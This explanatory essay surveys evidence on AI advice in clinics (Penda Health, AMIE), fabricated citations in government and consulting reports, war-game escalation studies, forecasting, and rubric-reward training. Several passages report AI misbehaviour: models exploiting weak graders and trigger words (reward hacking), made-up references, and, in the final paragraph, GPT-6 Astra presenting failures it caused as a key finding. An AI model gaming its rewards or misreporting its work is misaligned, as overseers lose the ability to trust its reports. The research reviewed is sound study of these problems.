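More worryingly, adding normal laboratory results to the case of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts stopped the product from showing its crisis banner, which directs users to a suicide helpline. The banner appeared in all 16 responses without the results and in none of the 16 with them. Blood tests can't rule out a risk of suicide, so normal results should not have affected the banner. Across 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

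Wu and colleagues tested more ordinary changes. For each case, specialists selected ten changes, such as an additional past illness, that should not have altered the recommendations. Every model did worse on the changed cases, although the specialised clinical tools lost less accuracy. The details added in these experiments were irrelevant or misleading, but not false. A false symptom or test result could be harder to handle, because giving the right advice might depend on whether the model questions it.

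### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Some of the best evidence that AI can reduce medical errors comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, provide most of the care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up stops the clinician from continuing until they acknowledge it.

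*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed a selection of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Judging by the published figures, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and about 55% had a treatment error. AI Consult also reduced omissions, including missing tests, patient history details and follow-up plans.

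Several of the study's researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the physicians judged written notes, which could improve more than the care itself. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes more rigorously, following 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the AI tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. Blinded reviewers again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, according to epocrates, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other.

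That difference wasn't statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 points more, or somewhat wider after accounting for each clinician treating many patients. So AI seems unlikely to have reduced treatment failures by more than about a fifth, but the trial could have missed a smaller reduction.

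Fewer errors may not produce a visible change within two weeks, because most primary care patients recover even after imperfect treatment. One clinical officer said she would have missed an infant's congenital heart defect without AI Consult (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If the officer had missed it, the child might have seemed well for the next 14 days, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

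The trial also found little sign that the tool caused harm. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 severe alerts safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse events to the tool. ReachMD reports that antibiotic-related costs were lower with AI, which could matter even if patients recovered equally quickly.

### AI that interviews or treats patients

Google's AMIE, a conversational system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviews patients before an appointment. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, asks questions based on that list, and invites the patient to correct its summary before suggesting any diagnosis. This could address the incomplete information that Bean and colleagues observed, because patients don't have to know in advance which symptoms matter.

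Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one recorded eight weeks later in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

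The 90% figure may be slightly too high. The doctors received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so the list could have influenced the diagnosis researchers later judged it against. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study also excluded mental health complaints. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations and noted one made-up statement. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits.

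Google announced the study in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that AI improves these relationships. It does show that AMIE can take a medical history from real patients under close supervision.

Trials of chatbots that treat patients have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial in which symptoms fell more among users of a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. The people on the waiting list received no comparable attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of having someone or something to talk to. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026)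 reports that a trial of another chatbot, used around pregnancy and birth, found no benefit.

### Who supplies the facts and who decides

The more encouraging studies involved a clinician, but they also differed in how the model got its information and when its advice appeared.

| Study | Who supplied the facts | Who decided | When advice appeared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Member of the public | Member of the public | On request | No better than usual sources |
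| Wu and colleagues, physicians | Physician, from a written case | Physician | On request | Better plans, but good advice often unused |
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officer, from an examination | Clinical officer | Automatically, during the visit | Fewer errors, no clear change in outcomes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Patient, answering AMIE's questions | Physician | Before the appointment | Useful preparation, no comparison group |

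A trained clinician can supply facts that patients can't, such as the sound of a heart murmur, and can recognise that an important measurement is missing. AI Consult also shows a red alert when vital signs are missing. A clinician can reject advice that doesn't suit the patient, but may not do so, given how often physicians followed planted errors.

Penda's experience offers some evidence that interrupting clinicians matters. Clinicians had to click a button to consult the first version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record. Automatic review should be particularly useful for catching omissions, because a clinician who hasn't thought of a test has no reason to ask about it. An alert that names the missing test gives the clinician a specific suggestion to accept or reject.

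Interruptions have to come at the right time and not too often. Penda considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions produced too many red alerts about minor gaps in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold. During the study, the share of AI-group visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid the errors themselves.

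These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The studies used different models, patients and measures of success, and Penda also trained and encouraged its staff to use the new version. A tool that gives poor advice automatically could easily do more harm than one that gives better advice only when asked.

People who can't easily see a clinician may have to choose between a chatbot, an internet search and doing nothing. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing carried more potential for harm than the advice of any model they tested, which is an argument for letting patients use chatbots. But doctors wrote the case descriptions given to those models. Ranji worked on the NOHARM study but, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The results from Bean and colleagues support that caution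 for the older models they tested, since people who relied on search or their own knowledge chose what to do as well as chatbot users did and were better at identifying what might be wrong.

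## Policy reports and strategic advice

A policy report lacks the checks that exist in law and medicine, such as an opposing lawyer paid to attack the work or a patient whose condition might show that it was wrong. The government that commissioned the report often likes its conclusions, and few of the people it affects will read the footnotes. Footnotes are the easiest part to check, so errors in them give some idea of how closely anyone examined the rest.

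### Invented sources in government reports

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and the department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret".

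The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the errors from a journalist, whose enquiry of 22 August 2025 is among the emails in its *Documents released under FOI*. The enquiry listed two non-existent books by Crawford, which the report cited on six pages, and a real article cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used that article to support design principles for the software, but according to the enquiry, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

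Deloitte had permission to use AI to analyse computer code. In September it told Australia's finance department that it had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI. It demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department has since replaced the report twice, most recently in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

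The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025, on chronic illness in children, cited more than 500 sources. Seven of them did not appear to exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*. Several researchers named as authors told the reporters that they had never written the papers. The reporters also found that the MAHA report misrepresented other studies. It cited one review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not looked at therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

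Officials blamed formatting and replaced the missing sources. They did not admit to using AI, but Marler's *MAHA and AI* cites a Washington Post review that found a tag left by OpenAI's software in some of the links. The tag is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect references, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the text.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such cases within months. In September 2025 Radio-Canada reported false citations in the Education Accord, a plan for the province's schools, as CTV News recounts. Its two lead authors said they could "only assume that it happened with government", according to *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* in The Independent, a local news site. In November The Independent found at least four false citations in a 526-page health staffing plan,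 for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte Canada later said it had "selectively used" AI to support citations but not to write the plan, according to a news summary on Ground News.

South Africa's government withdrew its first draft national policy on AI on 26 April 2026, about two weeks after releasing it and a day after the news site News24 reported that the draft cited made-up research. At least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the minister responsible called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

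Consulting firms have made the same mistake in their own marketing. According to Sherman's *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (2026), KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, analysed its 45 citations. In July 2026 the same problem came to light at PwC, whose flawed reports were meant to attract clients in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). In November critics accused Accenture of publishing research with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026).

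| Report | Who exposed the false sources | Time from publication | Was AI use admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | A researcher who knew the supposed author | About a month | Yes, for citations and a case summary |
| MAHA report, United States | Reporters who asked the named authors | One week | No, inferred from tags in links |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland | Reporters who asked the named authors | Six months | Yes, for citations |
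| Draft AI policy, South Africa | Reporters | About two weeks | The minister thought it likely |
| KPMG | A company selling detection software | Eight months | Inferred from the citations |

### How outsiders catch them, and what they miss

No client discovered the fake references in these reports by checking them. The fakes were convincing because they usually attached a plausible title to a real researcher in the field. This also made them easy to expose, because anyone could ask the researcher. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, told The Independent (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*) that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study cited in the staffing plan and had never had the financial data to do it.

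Checking a sample of citations reliably finds fakes only if there are many of them. A Washington Post count found 522 research footnotes in an early version of the MAHA report. An official who checked 20 of them at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding one of the seven missing sources. In the South African draft, where one academic reference in ten was fictitious, checking 20 would have turned up a fake nearly nine times out of ten. Two or three invented sources could easily go unnoticed in a report without prominent critics.

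Institutions have tended to respond that the errors don't affect the conclusions. Deloitte said this in Australia, as did officials defending the MAHA report and the Education Accord. This can be true, since much of the Australian review concerned computer code and business rules, which don't depend on a law professor's book. Newfoundland's health department told Ricochet and The Independent that the lasting value of its plan was a model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations hadn't affected.

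But the staffing plan also states that incentives to keep staff cost less than recruiting and training new ones, and it cited MacLeod's non-existent study as evidence. The claim may be right, but without the study, a minister deciding how to spend a health budget has only Deloitte's word for it. If a recommendation stays the same when its evidence is removed, it probably wasn't based on that evidence.

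Consulting firms also face little outside discipline. A resident complained about the staffing plan to the province's accounting regulator, which concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, which is not a registered accounting firm, and the province does not regulate consulting as a profession. Emails obtained by Ricochet and The Independent say Deloitte approved a draft government press statement about the errors. The department says it consulted the firm only to confirm a review's timetable.

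### Consultants who did worse with AI

A report can cite only real sources and still recommend the wrong thing. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of AI on this kind of work, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) experiment mentioned earlier. The experiment involved 758 consultants and GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

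About half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which suited GPT-4. Those with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. The researchers designed the other consultants' task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. These consultants had to advise a fictitious company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from staff interviews that contained details that changed the answer.

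About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those given only AI and 60% of those also given a short introduction to writing prompts. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. But their written recommendations were rated higher for quality even when the conclusion was wrong, so a client who judged the work by reading it would have been more satisfied with worse advice.

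The researchers deliberately looked for a task where AI would cause problems, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure the harm AI does to consulting in general. A current model might well interpret the interviews correctly. Users would still have trouble telling which questions a model is likely to get wrong, since nothing about the brand question showed that it was harder for the model than the shoe question. Questioning the answer may not help much either, because GPT-4 defended its recommendations when BCG consultants challenged them.

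Newer studies mostly measure how experts rate the work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and experts rated the ideas of people working alone with AI about as highly as those of pairs without it. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Both are good evidence that AI produces work that experts like. Neither tested whether the products would sell or the plans would succeed, so they can't rule out that AI improves a document while making its conclusion worse, as happened at BCG.

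### A business mentor in Kenya

Researchers can measure the results of advice if enough people receive it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some of the owners a GPT-4 mentor to consult over WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, then tracked revenues and profits for several months.

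On average the mentor made no difference. But businesses that were doing well at the start improved by 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those doing badly fell by 8 to 10%. An early version suggested that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. A later one put more weight on which suggestions owners chose to carry out. The mentor offered everyone both generic tips and more specific ideas, and stronger owners seem to have been better at picking the ones that suited their business.

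If that explanation is right, a better model might not close the gap. Cutting prices or spending more on advertising is reasonable advice for some shops but ruinous for one with thin margins, and often only the owner knows the margins. This resembles the medical trials in which members of the public left out the symptom that mattered. A newer model might ask about margins before recommending anything, so the trial is worth repeating with one. Splitting the sample by earlier performance leaves fewer businesses in each group, so the size of the two effects is less certain than the fact that they differed.

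### Fashionable answers

One way to test strategic advice without waiting for results is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) did roughly this in a *Harvard Business Review* article. They asked leading models to choose between opposed strategies, such as competing on low cost or on a distinctive product, and replacing workers with automation or using it to assist them. The models tended to choose the option that is more fashionable in management writing, such as the distinctive product, even for very different companies. The article calls this "trendslop". Adding more detail about the company changed the answers only modestly.

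Strategic advice that ignores a company's circumstances can still look accurate. If a distinctive product is the right strategy for 70% of companies, an adviser that recommends it to everyone is right 70% of the time without reading anything about them. The other 30% get a fluent argument for the wrong strategy. These companies also have the most to gain from a good adviser, because the conventional answer they could find in a business book is wrong for them.

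It isn't clear how much approval training contributes to a model's preference for innovation over low prices. Business writers praise innovation far more often, so a model could pick up the preference in pretraining. Raters who have never run the company could then reinforce it, since a recommendation to innovate and invest in people is hard to object to. Separating the two effects would require comparing the same model before and after approval training. Comparing its answers with those of human consultants would also help, because they read the same business writing.

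### Simulated crises

Researchers can't test advice on nuclear war in a randomised trial, so they have used simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms, but they rarely launched nuclear strikes.

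GPT-4 before approval training was the most erratic and violent of the five models. The comparison is loose, because a model without this training needs different prompts and follows them less well. Still, if approval training changed anything here, it probably made the model more restrained, a benefit that is easy to overlook when focusing on flattery and false confidence.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as rival nuclear powers, explaining their reasoning at each turn. They reasoned about the other side's intentions and sometimes signalled one thing and did another. In 95% of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to surrender or accommodate its opponent, although both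 were options. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games and much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

The 95% comes from games in which models played leaders in a contest with a winner, so it is not the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a president. The models may have treated the contest as just a game, since nobody would die, and the texts they learned from include many thrillers and works of deterrence theory in which leaders escalate. No human group played the same games for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared older models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups often made similar choices, but the models were more aggressive in some respects, and their choices shifted with the instructions they received.

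The simulations are better evidence about how stable the advice is. If adding a deadline turns a cautious player into an aggressive one, an official who mentions a deadline in a prompt could get quite different advice from a colleague who leaves it out, and neither would know. No model ever conceded, which also matters because an adviser's main contribution is often an option the leader hadn't considered. A leader who asks for options and never sees a concession may not notice that it is missing. This assumes that models advise as they play, which researchers should test directly by asking models to brief a decision-maker and comparing the options they list with those of experienced diplomats.

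### Why results rarely correct the advice

Bad advice can be hard to detect even after the results are in, because a client, like a hospital deciding whether to operate, sees only the results of the option it chose. Newfoundland's staffing plan is supposed to guide hiring for ten years. If the province follows it and nurses are still leaving in 2032, the plan may have been wrong, or it may have prevented something worse. Wages in Ontario, the price of housing and the next pandemic will also affect the figures, and no one can observe what would have happened without the plan. In Kenya, the researchers could compare businesses that had the mentor with several hundred that did not, but the average result still didn't show that the advice was helping some owners and hurting others.

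Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose that one adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%, a valuable difference. A client that doesn't know which adviser it has hired, and sees one success, should raise the probability that it has the better one from 50% to only about 55%. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart by ordinary statistical standards, the client would need to see nearly 400 decisions from each. A large company might make a handful of comparable decisions in a decade, probably under different chief executives.

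The people best placed to judge whether advice worked also have reasons not to. An executive who approved a strategy is unlikely to commission a study of whether it failed, and advisers can usually blame the way the client carried it out. This was true of human consultants before language models existed, but different consultants make different mistakes. If thousands of companies ask the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect every company that uses it at once, and comparing those companies wouldn't reveal it, because they would all have followed the same advice.

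### Forecasting

Forecasting is the part of strategic judgment for which the truth does arrive. "Will the central bank cut rates by March?" has an answer in March, and someone can ask hundreds of such questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

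q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecaster. The first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. A bold forecast of 95% has a worse expected score, 0.36, but a rater might well prefer it.

Karger and colleagues (2024) created *ForecastBench*, which tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training text. It compares the models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In the first results, the superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did about as well as the public.

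By October 2025 the best model on the benchmark, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). That gap is about the difference between giving 68% and 72% to events that all happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extrapolated from past progress that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably narrowed further and may have closed. Models did well on prediction-market questions partly because some prompts included the current market price, which a model can copy. But a system from the start-up Mantic that has to do its own research came eighth in a Metaculus forecasting tournament in the summer of 2025, ahead of most of the human entrants.

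AI can also improve people's forecasts. In an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), 991 people forecast six events with help from either a GPT-4 assistant or a much weaker model. The GPT-4 assistant improved accuracy by roughly a quarter. A version told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen helped about as much, so part of the benefit may have come from having something to argue with, though six questions are too few to settle that.

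Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to one another became more cautious. But everyone was forecasting the same share, so the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in a different month.

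Forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so a developer can train a model on them without asking people which answers they prefer. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on prediction-market questions that had resolved after the model's training text ended. Their 14-billion-parameter model became about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. The outcomes provide something close to an automatic check on a kind of judgment that normally has none, and training on them rewards the model for expressing justified doubt.

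It is less certain how far forecasting skill carries over to advice, which requires predicting what would happen under each of several choices. For instance, a government could ask its advisers how likely a nurse recruited locally is to still be in post after three years, and how likely a nurse recruited from abroad is. If it hires several hundred of each, it can check both forecasts and see which adviser was closer. If it follows the plan and recruits only locally, it can never check the second forecast, and a model that was badly wrong about it will keep its good record.

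## Expert checklists as a substitute for approval, and how much of the gap they close

Most advice is never checked against outcomes the way a forecast is, so developers have looked for something better than asking raters which answer they prefer. One option is the rubric reward, in which a grader model scores an answer against a checklist. It helps most with omissions, which raters seldom notice.

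### How a checklist becomes a reward

In a rubric reward, every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The grader gives each criterion k a mark gₖ, which is 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the reward is

R = [ Σ₊ wₖ · gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

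Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. R is therefore the weighted share of the list that the answer gets right. An invented checklist for the 62-year-old man with low iron might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer on diet and tablets | Same answer plus a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends examining the gut for bleeding | +10 | No | Yes |
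| Says that black stools need prompt attention | +5 | No | No |
| Explains how to take iron tablets | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that a better blood count rules out a serious cause | −6 | No | No |
| Reward | | 9/24 = 38% | 19/24 = 79% |

A lay rater might well have preferred the shorter answer. Under the checklist, that answer loses ten points for the missing referral, whether or not a reader would have noticed.

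The model still has to include the referral at least occasionally. In the usual algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer omits the referral, they all lose the same ten points and the model learns nothing from the omission. If the model includes the referral in 5% of its answers, a group of 16, the size Mahmoud and colleagues used, has a 56% chance of containing at least one answer with it, compared with about 10% for the two answers in an ordinary human comparison.

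Experts write some of these lists. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of 5,000 medical conversations. Training needs many more lists, and models often write them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on criteria from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers.

### Mistakes by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between the training grader's marks and the panel's must come from the grading.

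Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and measured how much of this new credit was for things that all three panel members agreed the answer had not done. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the small model did.

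Testing the weak grader before training would have made it look much safer than it was. On the original model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited about 10%. But training favours answers the grader overrates, so those answers become more common.

The graders made a few recurring kinds of mistakes. If a criterion required an answer to recommend examining the gut and explain why, a grader might credit an answer that gave only the recommendation. It might also count "your doctor will run any necessary tests" or a general remark about bowel health as recommending the examination. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both.

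*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. In one study, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to include a trigger in every answer. A vague criterion such as "well organized" can easily become such a trigger, because one tidy template can satisfy it on thousands of prompts.

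The weak grader's effect also appeared on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21% to 29%, then lost a quarter of that gain as training continued. The model trained with the strong grader reached 32% and stayed there.

Asking three frontier models to check every stage of training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They have the model write answers while it can see the checklist, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. If training is working, the model increasingly answers as it would with the checklist, even when it can't see it. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

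Reading the checklist raised the model's score more than training with the weak grader did. The untrained model satisfied about 75% of the medical criteria, by weight, when it could read them and 25% when it couldn't. Training never raised the score without the checklist above 38%. Some of the gain from reading the criteria is trivial, because many of them state the fact that the answer should contain. But the gain also suggests that the model was often able to provide what a criterion required and didn't identify the need for it from the question alone.

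### What the checklist leaves out

Better grading solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the checklist, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

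| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the lists reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of explanation, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Experts can fairly easily list what an answer about low iron should mention, but nobody can list every way it might mislead.

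The trained model did what these weights rewarded. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The weighted share of inclusion criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and adding a sentence that tells the patient to consult a doctor takes almost no effort.

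The yes-or-no marks probably make this worse. A typical avoidance criterion is that the answer "contains no medically incorrect statements". An answer with six false statements is marked the same as an answer with one. After the first mistake, the model can keep adding doubtful claims that might match another criterion, without being marked down further under this one. The original model already failed criteria of this type more often than it met them.

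This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights and training again. The judges' instructions may also account for some of the result. Without the checklist, the judges used a guide that scored factual correctness by the number of errors and penalized long answers with several mistakes. Under such a guide, a model that makes errors at a constant rate will score worse if it writes nearly three times as much. That may be roughly what happened, because satisfying more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims but barely with a higher proportion of false claims. Still, the number of errors is arguably the right measure for a patient who might act on any one of them.

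All the judges were also language models. On individual criteria, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts have agreed with one another in published tests, but no doctor compared the answers from before and after training. A unanimous verdict from three models is also weaker evidence than one from three independent doctors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier models used as judges provide only about two independent votes.

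Checklists written by physicians are somewhat better balanced. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to things an answer should avoid, more than twice the share in RubricHub. When the judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without a checklist, they still preferred the original model to the one trained on the other lists, but in only about 57% of the clear verdicts. The physicians' lists don't explain this narrower margin, since the model hadn't trained on them. The margin was narrower because the trained model's answers to these questions had lengthened less.

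### Repairs

The simplest fix is to make the checklist harder to predict. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same trick earning a reward every time. It scored all the answers in a group against the same shortened list to keep their scores comparable.

| Model with 8 billion parameters, scored by a stronger judge | Best score in training | Average late in training |
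|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full checklist | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full checklist | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria made the late decline smaller but didn't stop it, and it barely changed the best score. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have got a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. The method is therefore mainly useful to developers who can't tell where the peak is, which is usually the case when the training reward keeps climbing.

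Checklists often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a unit, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Randomly dropping criteria leaves the balance between what to include and what to avoid roughly as it was, so it can't add a penalty that was missing from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria aimed at known faults, or rewriting the list as the model's habits change during training, but they did not try these. Writing good criteria for what to avoid takes expert time, and someone has to notice a new habit before writing a criterion against it.

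### Mathematics, code and professional work

If checklists had closed the gap completely, models would now be about as good at law and medicine as they are at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. It also reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

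Scores on professional work are lower, though they have risen quickly. In blind comparisons on OpenAI's *GDPval*, the best model beat or tied human professionals about 48% of the time in September 2025. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 three months later. PRBench, a 2025 test from Scale AI, uses checklists written by lawyers and finance professionals. When it came out, the best models scored 39% on its hardest finance tasks and 37% on its hardest law tasks.

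Newer tests show a gap remains. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

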